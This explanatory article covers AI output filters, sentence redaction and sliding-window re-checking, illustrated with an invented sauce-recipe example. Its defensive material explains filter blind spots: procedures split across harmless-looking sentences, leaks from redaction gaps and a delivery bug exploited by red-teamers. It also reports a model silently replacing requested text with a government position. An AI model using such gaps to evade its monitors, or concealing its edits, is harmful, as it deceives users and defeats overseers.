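# Redacting harmful sentences in AI output and re-checking the text in sliding windows

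## What an output filter reads and what it can do

An output filter is a program that reads a language model's answer and decides what the user may see. Companies that run chatbots use one because models trained to refuse dangerous requests still sometimes answer them. The simplest filter allows or blocks the whole answer. A finer one removes only the sentences it classifies as harmful, so the user doesn't get a flat refusal when most of the answer is fine. But a set of instructions can be harmful as a whole even if no single sentence in it looks harmful, so some systems score several sentences together, in a window that moves along the text.

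### From the model to the screen

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word, and it writes them one at a time. Given the user's request x and the tokens it has already written, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws the next one from that distribution, adds it to the text and starts again. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, write the step as

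yₜ ~ p( · | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),  t = 1, …, T

where T is the length at which the model stops. When token 40 appears, token 41 does not exist yet, so nobody can check it.

A long answer can take many seconds to finish, so most chat products stream it, showing each piece of text as it arrives. An output filter sits between the model and the screen, unlike an input filter, which reads the user's request before the model starts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the AI company Anthropic that uses both.

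The order of checking and release matters as much as the quality of the filter. In *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, Frost (2026) describes a safe loop in which the filter adds the next chunk of text to what came before, checks the result, and only then releases or withholds the chunk. A filter that checks after release can correctly flag harmful text and still fail, because the user has already received it. Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem when they paid outsiders to try to break their system. One report at first looked like a complete success, but a fault in the delivery code had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the output.

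### A sauce recipe in ten sentences

The worked examples all use the same harmless text. An invented company sells Old Quay sauce and forbids its chatbot from revealing the recipe. A user asks about the sauce, and the model answers in ten sentences. The scores in the last column are also invented.

| | Sentence | What it does | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | A genuine bottle of Old Quay sauce has its batch number pressed into the glass, while a counterfeit has a paper sticker. | helps buyers spot counterfeits | 0.32 |
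| S2 | People have been pouring it over chips since the 1950s. | filler | 0.02 |
| S3 | The secret ingredient in Old Quay sauce is black garlic. | names the secret openly | 0.97 |
| S4 | Onions turn sweet if you cook them slowly in butter for forty minutes. | part of the method | 0.11 |
| S5 | A cup of cider vinegar will lift whatever has stuck to the bottom of the pan. | part of the method | 0.12 |
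| S6 | Every family has its own opinion about what to eat with it. | filler | 0.03 |
| S7 | Anything soft and sticky blends better if you warm it in the pan for five minutes first. | part of the method | 0.14 |
| S8 | A blended sauce tastes rounder after three weeks in a sealed jar. | part of the method | 0.15 |
| S9 | It also makes a good present. | filler | 0.01 |
| S10 | Counterfeiters refill used bottles, so send back any bottle whose cap turns without a click. | helps buyers spot counterfeits | 0.38 |

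S1 and S10 serve as defensive context, meaning text on a dangerous subject that helps people avoid, detect or treat the harm. S4, S5, S7 and S8 could each appear in any cookery column, but together they give the method. They form an assembled procedure, the term used below for a set of harmful instructions whose sentences each pass the filter when read alone.

### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

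Most filters use a classifier, a model that takes a text and returns a score from 0 to 1 estimating how likely the text is to be harmful. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023) trained a language model to begin its reply with "safe" or "unsafe", and took the score from the probability of that first token. Sharma and colleagues instead added a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a score at every token of the answer.

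The threshold is the score at which the filter acts. Yu and colleagues call it η and set the decision d to 1 (block or revise) if the score reaches η, and to 0 (release) otherwise. Some systems have a middle category. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a "controversial" label for text on which reasonable policies differ. The operator can count this text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

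A missed detection is a harmful text that the filter passes. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. In the sauce text, five of the ten sentences belong to the recipe. At a threshold of 0.50 the filter flags only S3, so it misses four recipe sentences and has no false positives. At 0.30 it also flags S1 and S10, which are two of the five harmless sentences, or 40%, and it still misses the same four. It flags the method only when the threshold drops to about 0.10, where it flags seven of the ten sentences. Lowering a threshold usually reduces misses and increases false positives. Here, lowering it from 0.50 to 0.30 only adds false positives, because the defensive sentences score higher than the four missed harmful ones.

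Published error rates mostly count answers rather than sentences. Counted that way, the filter at 0.50 makes no error here, because the answer contains a secret and the filter flagged it. That measure may be good enough for a filter that stops at the first alarm, but it is wrong for one that cuts out S3 and delivers the remaining nine sentences, because it doesn't count errors on individual sentences.

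Streaming makes false alarms more likely because the filter checks the same answer many times. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several streaming filters, counts an answer as unsafe if the filter triggers at any point, and Yu and colleagues define their streaming false-positive rate the same way. If each check wrongly flagged a harmless text 0.5% of the time and the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over N checks would be 1 − (1 − 0.005)ᴺ. Yu and colleagues report an average answer of 160 tokens in 16 chunks. For an answer of that length, the chance would be 7.7% with one check per chunk and 55% with one check per token.

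Real checks are far from independent, since each reads nearly the same text as the one before, and the measured penalty is much smaller than this arithmetic suggests. Yu and colleagues argue that filters which judge every token raise frequent false alarms, but their own results are mixed. Their sentence-level filter flags 7.92% of the safe answers in one test collection, BeaverTails, while the token-level version of Qwen3Guard flags 10.79%. On two others, the token-level filter flags slightly fewer safe answers than the sentence-level one (3.80% against 4.62% on XSTest, and 4.00% against 4.49% on WildGuardTest). This may be partly because the Qwen Team flags an answer only after two unsafe tokens in a row.

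For the same purpose, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, let the operator choose k, the number of harmful tokens their monitor counts before it ends the answer. Raising k increases the share of alarms that are correct from about 0.84 to about 0.98, but lowers the share of harmful answers caught from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a small k for a children's service and a larger one for customer support.

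A streaming filter can also detect harm too late. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 813 unsafe answers, counting a filter as on time if its first alarm came by the end of the sentence that human or automatic labels marked as the start of the harm. The paper's largest model raised its first alarm on time for 92.6% of the answers, late for 2.5% and never for 4.9%. It also flagged 4.5% of the harmless answers in a set worded much like unsafe requests. Because that set is a hard test, the 4.5% is not a forecast of everyday use.

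Figures from live services run much lower. Sharma and colleagues measured a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals on Anthropic's production traffic. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that a newer version flagged 0.05% of exchanges. That rate includes correct flags, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic. It does not measure how many harmful exchanges the filter missed.

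### How much text, and how often

Describing a filter as "token-level" or "sentence-level" conflates two separate choices: how often the filter checks and how much text it reads each time. Yu and colleagues formalise the first choice as a schedule. A token-level filter checks at positions 1, 2, …, T, a whole-answer filter checks only at the last position, T, and theirs checks at the end of every sentence. At each check, their filter reads the request and everything written so far, not just the latest sentence. The token-level Qwen3Guard also judges each token in the context of the ones before it.

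The second choice is easiest to see on the sauce text, at the moment when the model has just finished S5.

| Unit | Text that gets a score when S5 ends |
|---|---|
| Token | the last token of S5 |
| Sentence | S5 |
| Window (a run of W consecutive sentences or tokens; here W = 3 sentences) | S3, S4 and S5 |
| Prefix (everything from the first word) | S1 to S5 |
| Whole answer | nothing yet; S1 to S10 once the model has stopped |

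An exchange classifier, the kind that Cunningham and colleagues use, adds the user's request to the answer text that it reads.

Commercial services often split text by length instead, without regard to grammar. Amazon's cloud service applies its filter every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), which also gives an example with a three-character interval that splits a greeting into "Hel", "lo, " and so on. A 50-character chunk starting at S3 would end at "black g", just before the secret.

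A filter generally judges more accurately when it has more text to read. The Qwen Team reports a loss of about two points on its accuracy measure when a partial answer is judged token by token instead of as a complete answer. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the lack of later text, without which a filter tends to refuse sensitive but harmless content. For example, the first half of S10, "Counterfeiters refill used bottles", could open a set of instructions for counterfeiters, and only the second half turns it into advice for buyers. A filter that waits for the full stop avoids that mistake. Waiting does not help with S7, because the complete sentence looks harmless on its own.

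### From finished answers to unfinished ones

The first chatbot filters were modelled on the moderation of online posts, where the text is complete before anyone checks it. Unlike older tools, Llama Guard, in December 2023, treated the user's messages and the model's answers as separate tasks and let the operator rewrite the list of forbidden categories, but it was still built to judge finished answers. Some developers then applied such classifiers to text that was still being generated, and Li and colleagues showed in June 2025 that this can greatly increase false alarms. A seven-billion-parameter model they trained on complete answers wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when it checked them whole and 36.8% when it checked them as they grew. Their own monitor, trained on labels for individual words, lowered the false-alarm rate to 2.3% and needed on average only the first 18% of a harmful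 answer to flag it. The test answers came from the same collection as the training answers, so it would probably do worse on other data. Sharma and colleagues had already trained a classifier for partial text in January 2025, and the Qwen Team released an open one that October. Work from 2026 varies what the filter predicts and when. Kavumba and colleagues scored a partial answer by how harmful its likely continuations are, Yu and colleagues moved the check to the end of the sentence, and Frost returned to fixed text patterns, which a program can match exactly wherever the text is cut off but which miss paraphrases.

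### Five things a filter can do

Once a filter has a verdict, it can pass the text, redact it (remove or mask a part and deliver the rest), replace it with other text, stop the answer, or withdraw what the user has already seen. Computer scientists worked out many of these options long before chatbots. Frost traces them to two families of monitoring programs: security automata, which watch a sequence of actions and stop it before a forbidden action, and edit automata, which can also suppress, insert or transform single actions.

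Which of the five actions a filter can take depends on timing. Redaction and replacement work only on text the user has not yet received, so the system must hold some text back until it has been checked. Amazon's service offers an asynchronous mode that sends every chunk immediately and runs the check in the background. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that in this mode inappropriate text may reach the user before the scan completes, that the filter can then block only later chunks, and that sensitive information cannot be masked. Text already on the screen can only be withdrawn, and Li and colleagues count this as a leak because the user has had time to read it.

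Stopping the answer is the most common action in the research on streaming. *FreoStream* lets its filter either continue or block at each token, and the monitors of Li and colleagues and of Sharma and colleagues also end the answer. A product can make the stop less abrupt. For example, the proxy that Cisco AI Defense documents sends the user a block message and closes the stream. Li and colleagues mention gentler responses, such as having the model write the answer again or sending the request to a different model.

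Stopping an answer discards much harmless text. In the 12,677 harmful answers to harmful prompts that Li and colleagues collected, a language model labelled only 46% of the sentences as harmful. Some of the other 54% may still be steps of a harmful procedure that look ordinary on their own. The sauce answer has both harmless sentences and steps of this kind. If the filter stops at S3, the buyer never gets the advice in S10. If it redacts S3 and continues, the buyer gets S10, but also S4, S5, S7 and S8.

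## Removing blocked sentences and keeping the rest

To deliver the sauce answer without S3, a filter splits the answer into sentences, scores each one, replaces those that reach the threshold, repairs whatever the removal broke and sends the result. At a threshold of 0.50, it removes only S3 and keeps the advice in S1 and S10, as well as the four method sentences. The splitting and repairs cause most of the practical problems.

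### Splitting the answer

A simple splitter cuts wherever a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark comes before a space. This works for the sauce text, but it splits "Add approx. 200 ml of vinegar" into "Add approx." and "200 ml of vinegar", so the classifier scores the quantity separately from its verb.

*Beyond Truncation* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) describes these problems in a program that deletes sentences from a model's answer during generation. The program was meant to make answers shorter, not safer, and deleted only sentences that seemed to repeat earlier text, but a safety filter has to cut sentences in the same way. The program ends a span at a sentence boundary, at a line break or after 48 tokens, and it ignores the full stops in list markers, decimals and abbreviations. Even so, the first version sometimes cut inside "e.g." and left fragments behind.

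Cutting at line breaks makes each list item its own span, and an item often makes no sense without the line that introduces it. For example, the item "black garlic" under the heading "Ingredients of Old Quay sauce:" contains nothing for a classifier to flag when it is scored without the heading. The filter can attach the heading to every item before scoring, but this may also raise the scores of harmless items.

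List formatting can also distort a score. Alyosify and colleagues gave a duplicated list item to a classifier that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. The estimate was 0.009 with the list markers and 0.995 without them. A harm classifier may be less sensitive to formatting, but stripping it before scoring takes almost no work.

Code and tables are harder to redact than prose, because a program missing one line may not run and a table missing a cell may mislead. Alyosify and colleagues never delete code, table rows, headings or a lead-in that ends in a colon. A safety filter can't follow that rule, because harmful material can appear in a table as easily as in a paragraph. It can instead keep or remove the whole block.

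### Repairing what the removal broke

Removing S3 makes S6 unclear, even though the filter never flagged S6. S6 is "Every family has its own opinion about what to eat with it", where "it" means the sauce named in S3. Without S3, the last mention of the sauce is in S1, and the nearest candidates for "it" are a pan and a cup of vinegar. The filter can repair S6 by replacing "it" with "Old Quay sauce". At a threshold of 0.30, the filter would also remove S1, and the answer would open with "People have been pouring it over chips since the 1950s", where "it" refers to nothing.

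The program of Alyosify and colleagues restores a deleted span if the next one opens with a pronoun or a connective. A safety filter cannot restore S3, so it must edit or remove the sentence that depends on it. Editing can put the secret back into the text. If the model had followed S3 with "It gives the sauce its dark colour", a program that mechanically replaces the pronoun would write "Black garlic gives the sauce its dark colour". The filter should take replacement words only from the sentences it is delivering, and then score the edited sentence again.

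Alyosify and colleagues hide a span from the reader but leave it in the model's context, the text from which the model computes its next token. The model therefore writes the same answer it would have written without the redaction, and the reader sees that answer with the hidden spans missing. The model can still refer back to a hidden sentence several paragraphs later. Removing the sentence from the context would prevent this, but the model might then write it again.

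The damage done by deletion is hard to measure automatically. Alyosify and colleagues ran their first version on 670 public prompts with three models, and the results scored well on every automatic measure. They then read 936 of the deletions and found that 59% had removed real content or damaged the form of the answer. In a list of names, for example, the program kept "It is a unisex name" after one entry and deleted it after others, as if it were repetition. A language model used as a judge rated about nine in ten of the harmful deletions as recoverable from the remaining text.

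A much stricter threshold barely helped. The program deleted far less, but about 60% of the remaining deletions still did damage. A revised version, which among other changes compared a list item only with text in the same item, did damage in 37 of 363 deletions on new prompts, or about 10%. A safety filter deletes different sentences for a different reason, so neither percentage predicts its error rate. But an operator who checks redacted answers only with automatic quality scores could miss most of the damage.

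### A marker, a silent cut or a new sentence

The filter can fill the place of S3 in several ways.

| Form | What stands in place of S3 | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Visible marker | (One sentence removed: confidential recipe.) | that something is missing, where it was and why |
| Silent deletion | nothing; S4 follows S2 | nothing; the answer looks complete |
| Rewritten sentence | The company keeps the recipe for Old Quay sauce secret. | that a secret exists, but not that a filter changed the answer |

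When the filter cuts a sentence without leaving a marker, the text still reads smoothly, so the reader may not notice a mistaken cut. If the filter wrongly removes S1 this way, the buyer learns to check the cap but not the batch number, and a counterfeit with a good cap will pass for genuine. With a marker, the buyer at least knows to look for the rest of the advice elsewhere.

Rewriting suits cases where the missing detail hardly matters to the reader. *CTIGuardian* (2025) describes a privacy filter that gives a language model a few examples of redacted text and asks it to remove sensitive details, such as email addresses, while keeping the output natural, "without drawing attention to the redaction". Rewriting a safety instruction this way could badly mislead readers.

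Some researchers object to any change that the user can't see. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports what models did when asked to repeat a text. GPT-5 removed the problematic sections and then acknowledged shortening the text more often than any other model did. DeepSeek replaced a text about Taiwan with the Chinese government's position and did not mention the change. The paper calls such partial compliance deceptive because the model appears cooperative while it follows its own constraints. That charge is much stronger against DeepSeek's substitution than against an omission the model admits to. Cuts inside a quotation can also misrepresent the person quoted.

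For decades, American law has required visible markers in a similar case, the redaction of federal records. The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to federal agency records, with nine exemptions for matters such as national security, personal privacy and trade secrets. Since 1974 the Act has required an agency that withholds part of a record to release "any reasonably segregable portion" of the rest. Later amendments require the agency to show how much it deleted and under which exemption, at the place of the deletion if technically feasible. The agency may leave the marker out only if the marker itself would harm the interest that the exemption protects.

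In *Mead Data Central v. Department of the Air Force* (1977), a federal appeals court held that an agency may withhold harmless passages only if they are "inextricably intertwined" with exempt ones. It added that courts need not make agencies spend significant time separating out disjointed words and phrases that carry little information. Both points apply fairly well to chatbots. S1 and S10 make sense without S3, so there is no reason to withhold them, but if redaction would leave only scraps of an answer, a refusal may be better. But the Freedom of Information Act doesn't bind AI companies, and it lets people who request records challenge a deletion in court, which chatbot users can rarely do.

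### Teaching a classifier to keep the defensive sentences

S1 and S3 both mention Old Quay sauce. A classifier trained on harmful text about the sauce and harmless text about everything else could learn to flag the name, and it would then remove the advice along with the secret. Its training data also needs to include harmless text about the sauce so that it can learn the difference.

Li and colleagues provide such examples within single answers. Their training dataset, FineHarm, has labels for individual words. To find the harmful words, they tried comparing the probabilities that a safety-trained model and its uncensored version gave to each word, and they also tried asking a strong language model to identify them. They rejected both methods after checking the results by hand.

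The final labelling method for FineHarm starts with a language model that labels every sentence as harmful or harmless. Every word in a harmless sentence gets the harmless label. In a harmful sentence, nouns, verbs and adjectives get the harmful label, but function words such as "of" don't. In the sauce text, "sauce" would be labelled harmful in S3 and harmless in S1. A classifier can't get both labels right by memorising the word, so it has to use the rest of the sentence. FineHarm also contains 6,091 harmless answers to harmful prompts.

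Li and colleagues also used the sentence labels to filter the collection, keeping a harmless answer only if the language model had labelled all its sentences harmless. The number of harmless answers fell from 29,564 to 16,245, while the number of harmful answers fell only from 14,064 to 12,837. If this rule caused most of the drop in harmless answers, it discarded many that contained one alarming sentence, and a classifier needs such examples to learn to keep S1. Li and colleagues concede that their labels may miss harm that depends on subtler aspects of meaning and context.

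To train classifiers against chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues listed harmful topics and harmless ones, such as high-school chemistry and the chemistry of fireworks, and had a language model generate examples from both lists. They then retrained the classifiers without the examples from the harmless list, leaving a fixed pool of ordinary conversations as the only harmless data. Including the harmless-topic examples improved robustness to attacks by over 40%.

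Harmless training examples help a classifier catch harmful text, probably because they allow a lower threshold. Sharma and colleagues choose thresholds that catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false alarms under a fixed limit. A classifier that gives high scores to ordinary chemistry needs a high threshold to stay under that limit, so it misses more attacks. Once the classifier has learned to give ordinary chemistry low scores, the operator can lower the threshold and catch more attacks.

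A second experiment divided the non-target topics into harmless chemistry, harmless subjects outside chemistry, and harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as financial fraud. Removing any of these groups from the training data made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. The fraud examples help by showing the classifier which kinds of harm are outside its task.

Training examples very close to the boundary between harmful and harmless text can also confuse a classifier. For an earlier system, Sharma and colleagues had generated harmless questions about dangerous subjects, including how civilians can protect themselves from chemical weapons. They left such questions out of the training data for the later classifiers, because preliminary tests suggested that they resembled the harmful categories too closely and made the data noisier. The later classifiers still struggled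 with difficult harmless text. They wrongly flagged 26% of the questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, compared with 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors. All these figures come from classifiers that block a whole exchange, and a filter that removes single sentences would have less context for each decision.

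### HiddenGuard

*HiddenGuard* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to combine detection and redaction in one system. It uses the language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes internally for each token, so it doesn't need a second large model to process the text again.

It has two trained parts. An activator looks at the text so far and produces a score s for whether anything harmful is going on. If s exceeds a threshold τ, the system enters redaction mode. In that mode a router, a small one-layer network, gives each new token its own score r. The system prints the word "REDACTED" in place of token j if

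s > τ and rⱼ > ξ

where ξ is the router's threshold. The language model still receives the original token, so it carries on as if nothing had happened. The router's formula also reads several tokens on each side of the one it scores, but in the published procedure for live use the system scores each token as soon as it appears, when the tokens to its right do not exist yet. Mei and colleagues don't explain how the two fit together.

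They measured success with pass@n%, which counts a harmful passage as redacted if the system masks at least n% of its tokens. They preferred n = 90 because their human annotators agreed that a passage with 90% of its tokens masked was sufficiently neutralised. S3 shows the weakness of that choice. If each of its ten words is treated as a token, the passage would count as redacted if the filter masked the first nine, even though "garlic" remained visible.

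The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine precision (the share of redactions that were correct) with recall (the share of harmful passages that the system redacted). The last two columns give the range over five kinds of attack. The baseline is the same language model trained to refuse.

| Language model | F1, all tokens masked | F1, at least 90% masked | Attacks that succeeded, refusal training | Attacks that succeeded, HiddenGuard |
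|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 | 0.91 | 10.2–37.3% | 1.1–4.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.90 | 11.6–40.0% | 0.9–6.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.85 | 0.96 | 60.1–82.7% | 2.1–15.2% |

Mei and colleagues claim an F1 above 0.90, but this holds only under the looser measure. The F1 of 0.85 for Mistral under the stricter measure looks like an error, because the precision and recall printed beside it (0.93 and 0.87) give an F1 of 0.90.

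HiddenGuard compares its redaction only with weaker versions of the same system. F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.65 without the activator and to 0.77 without the router. These drops support having both parts, but they don't show that HiddenGuard redacts better than an ordinary classifier applied sentence by sentence. Attacks succeeded much less often than against a model with no filter, but any competent output filter should reduce them. General ability fell only slightly, by at most 1.4 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

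### Redaction from written rules

HiddenGuard learns what counts as harmful from its training labels, so an operator who wants to protect a sauce recipe would have to label new data and retrain it. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules Using Instruction Tuning* (Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the operator writes the rule in ordinary language instead. The sauce company's rule might be "Remove anything that names an ingredient of Old Quay sauce. Keep advice on spotting counterfeits."

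A large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated the documents, rules, correct redactions and reasons for each redaction used to train a much smaller model, Phi 3.5. The training set included many passages with nothing to remove, so that the small model would learn to leave such text alone. To redact a document, the program divides it into chunks and gives the small model each chunk with the rule. The model returns a yes-or-no verdict, the sensitive passages, an explanation for each and a redacted copy of the chunk. The explanations let an auditor see which rule led to a deletion and disagree with it. Because the model writes the redacted copy, it could change words that it should only have copied. Deleting the listed passages from the original text would avoid that.

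Arunagiri and colleagues report that the model redacted over 95% of the content that human annotators had marked. They also claim high precision but give no figure for it, and a program that deleted everything would score 100% on the measure they do report. They work for Mphasis, an IT company. They built their own test set and didn't compare their system with any other. Written rules are convenient, but these results don't show how many harmless sentences a rule-based filter would keep.

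### Redaction, refusal and trained partial answers

The simplest alternative is to refuse the whole request. A refusal leaves no gaps in the text to repair and reveals almost nothing. But the buyer also loses S1 and S10, and people who are often refused answers to ordinary questions may stop asking.

OpenAI has tried to train the model itself to give the safe part of an answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) first describes the weakness of training a model to judge the user's intent. When asked for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics in two wordings, OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutral request in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

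Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead. During training the model receives a reward

r = h · s

where h is the answer's helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. With invented values, the full sauce answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might have h = 0.2 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.2, and advice on counterfeits with a note that the recipe is confidential might have h = 0.7 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.7. Training therefore favours the partial answer. Since the two values are multiplied, an answer that hints at the recipe (h = 0.9, s = 0.5) would still earn 0.45, more than the refusal. The scheme works best when the model can find a good safe answer, which then beats the hint.

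Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT to test two otherwise matched models, one trained to refuse and one trained on safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. On the malicious prompts it scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, partly because the scale by definition gives a flat refusal the lowest mark. Better evidence comes from human reviewers, who compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusing model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusing model's.

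The new models' failures tended to be less severe. Among unsafe answers to 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new training.

A model trained this way can write its answer around what it leaves out, so no pronoun refers to a missing sentence. It can also describe something in general terms, whereas a filter can only delete or keep a sentence. But the company has to retrain the model to change what it withholds, and a user may defeat the training by manipulating the model. A redacting filter works with any model, leaves a record of each deletion and can apply a new rule the same day. The two work well together, since the model writes a safe answer in most cases and the filter catches its mistakes. *CTIGuardian*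 also keeps a separate classifier for harmful requests, on the grounds that redaction alone would leave the model exposed to attack and could lower the quality of its output.

These methods don't make refusal obsolete. OpenAI's policy calls for a refusal when the user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information requested is general. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the wording of refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests are refused.

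### When the remaining text gives the secret away

Readers can sometimes work out what a redaction removed. If the filter masked only the words "black garlic", the sentence "The secret ingredient in Old Quay sauce is ..." would remain, and readers would know that an ingredient was missing. Removing the whole sentence hides that but leaves other clues, such as the advice in S7 to warm "anything soft and sticky" before blending it. An experienced cook who sees a marker about a confidential recipe just before the onions might soon think of black garlic.

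One reply is to test how often this works. Arunagiri and colleagues gave redacted documents to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it to restore the missing text. They calculated

reconstruction accuracy = M / N

where N is the number of sensitive tokens removed and M the number that Claude restored exactly, and report a value below 0.1. That is encouraging, but the test is lenient. A guess of "aged garlic" would count as at least partly wrong although it gives away most of the secret. The same model had also generated the training material, and today's models are much stronger guessers.

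Another reply is that a guess is less useful than an answer. Sharma and colleagues argue that non-experts usually can't check scientific claims, so they need information they can rely on. They illustrate how missing detail adds up with a simple model of a procedure in which every step must succeed. In this model, a step succeeds 95% of the time with full instructions, 50% with half the detail and 5% with less.

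Under this model, a cook with all five recipe sentences has a 77% chance of success (0.95⁵). Without S3, the chance falls to about 4% (0.95⁴ × 0.05). If clues in the remaining text give the cook a 50% chance of getting the missing step right, the overall chance rises to 41% (0.95⁴ × 0.50). These percentages are only illustrative, and real steps are not independent, but the example shows why an operator should judge a redaction by what readers can infer from the remaining text as well as by how much the filter removed.

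The operator can also make the gap less informative. A marker of fixed length doesn't reveal the length of the missing passage, and a general reason such as "removed under company policy" reveals less than "confidential recipe". Where any marker would give the secret away, the operator could leave it out, as under the exception in the Freedom of Information Act, but the reader then can't tell that the answer is incomplete. None of these measures removes the clue in S7. The filter would have to delete S7 too, but it has no basis for deleting it while it scores each sentence alone.

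## Why checking each sentence alone misses a procedure

After the filter removes S3, a cook who reads S4, S5, S7 and S8 in order still learns most of the recipe, though no single sentence contains that much of it. The cook learns to soften onions in butter, loosen the pan with vinegar, warm and blend the mixture, and keep it in a sealed jar.

### A definition

Let f(x) be the score a classifier gives to a text x, with η again as the threshold. Take some sentences a₁, …, aₙ from one answer and write A for the text they make when joined in their original order. The sentences form an assembled procedure if

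f(aᵢ) < η for every i from 1 to n, and f(A) ≥ η

Suppose a second invented classifier scores S4, S5, S7 and S8 at 0.08, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.09, slightly lower than the first classifier did, and scores the four together at 0.80. Both conditions hold at a threshold of 0.5.

The second condition relies on the classifier to judge the whole text correctly. If it gave the four sentences together a score of 0.20, the recipe would be just as complete, but the operator would get no warning. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids this problem by defining a split-up task as one whose parts together accomplish a harmful goal that no part accomplishes alone.

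Missing a procedure spread across several sentences differs from missing a single harmful sentence. If a classifier gave S3 a score of 0.30, that would be a mistake that better training could correct. But 0.08 is a sensible score for S4, which is ordinary advice about onions, so even a classifier that judged every sentence perfectly on its own would let the recipe through.

### What the sentences gain from one another

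Some of the information that separate checks miss is in the order of the sentences. S4 comes before S5, so the cook knows that the vinegar goes in after the onions have softened. If the model had listed the same four sentences backwards, the reader would have to work out the sequence. A classifier that scores S4 and S5 separately gives them the same scores in either order.

The quantities also depend on the surrounding sentences, because a number helps a cook only once it is tied to an ingredient and a stage of the method. From S5 alone, a reader learns only that a cup of vinegar is used to clean up a pan. With S4, the reader learns that the cup is for a pan of buttery onions. The same is true of the five minutes in S7 and the three weeks in S8.

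Some words also refer to things outside their own sentence. In S5, "whatever has stuck to the bottom of the pan" could be anything, but after S4 it must be onions. "The pan" in S7 is then the same pan. Real instructions use such words much more. "Then add it to the rest" names no ingredient, so a classifier that reads it alone has almost nothing to judge.

The four sentences also serve a common goal that none of them states. The user asked about Old Quay sauce and S1 is about it, so the reader takes the cooking tips as a description of how the company makes the sauce. The same four sentences would be harmless in reply to a question about onion chutney. Telling the two cases apart may therefore require the user's request as well as the answer, and an exchange classifier takes both as input.

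### Combining the separate scores

After scoring every sentence, a filter could try to combine the scores, which would take almost no extra computation. The table compares the four method sentences with a harmless text of twenty sentences that score 0.05 each.

| Way of combining the scores | Four method sentences | Twenty harmless sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.085 | 0.05 |
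| Sum | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Chance that at least one sentence is harmful | 0.30 | 0.64 |

The last row treats each score as a probability and the sentences as independent, which gives

1 − (1 − f(a₁)) × … × (1 − f(aₙ))

The combined score is 1 − 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.93 × 0.91 = 0.30 for the method sentences and 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64 for the harmless text. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter passes the method sentences and flags the harmless text.

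The rule mostly measures length. If each sentence scores 0.05, every harmless text of fourteen sentences or more reaches 0.5. The operator could lower the threshold to just under 0.30 to catch the recipe, but the filter would then flag harmless texts as short as seven sentences.

Dropping the assumption of independence wouldn't fix the rule, because the rule estimates the chance that at least one sentence is harmful by itself, and in an assembled procedure none is. A better classifier would give S4, S5, S7 and S8 scores even closer to 0, which would lower the combined score.

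The recipe's highest and average scores are both above those of the harmless text, and a threshold of 0.07 on either would separate the two examples. But the recipe scores slightly higher because its sentences mention ingredients and cooking times, as any harmless recipe would.

### Two texts with the same scores

Suppose the classifier also reads four unrelated tips from a newspaper's cookery page and happens to give them the same scores.

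| Score | Method sentence | Unrelated tip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | S4, onions in butter | Rinse rice first if you want separate grains. |
| 0.10 | S5, vinegar in the pan | A spoonful of sugar softens the taste of tinned tomatoes. |
| 0.07 | S7, warming before blending | Pastry browns faster near the top of the oven. |
| 0.09 | S8, three weeks in a jar | Most stews taste better the next day. |

The left-hand text gives away the company's method and the right-hand text gives away nothing. A program that sees only the scores receives the list 0.08, 0.10, 0.07, 0.09 both times, so it must make the same decision both times. In symbols, if f(aᵢ) = f(bᵢ) for every i, then

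g(f(a₁), …, f(aₙ)) = g(f(b₁), …, f(bₙ))

for every function g. It makes no difference whether g is an average or a large neural network trained on millions of score lists. If one text is harmful and the other isn't, g is wrong about one of them.

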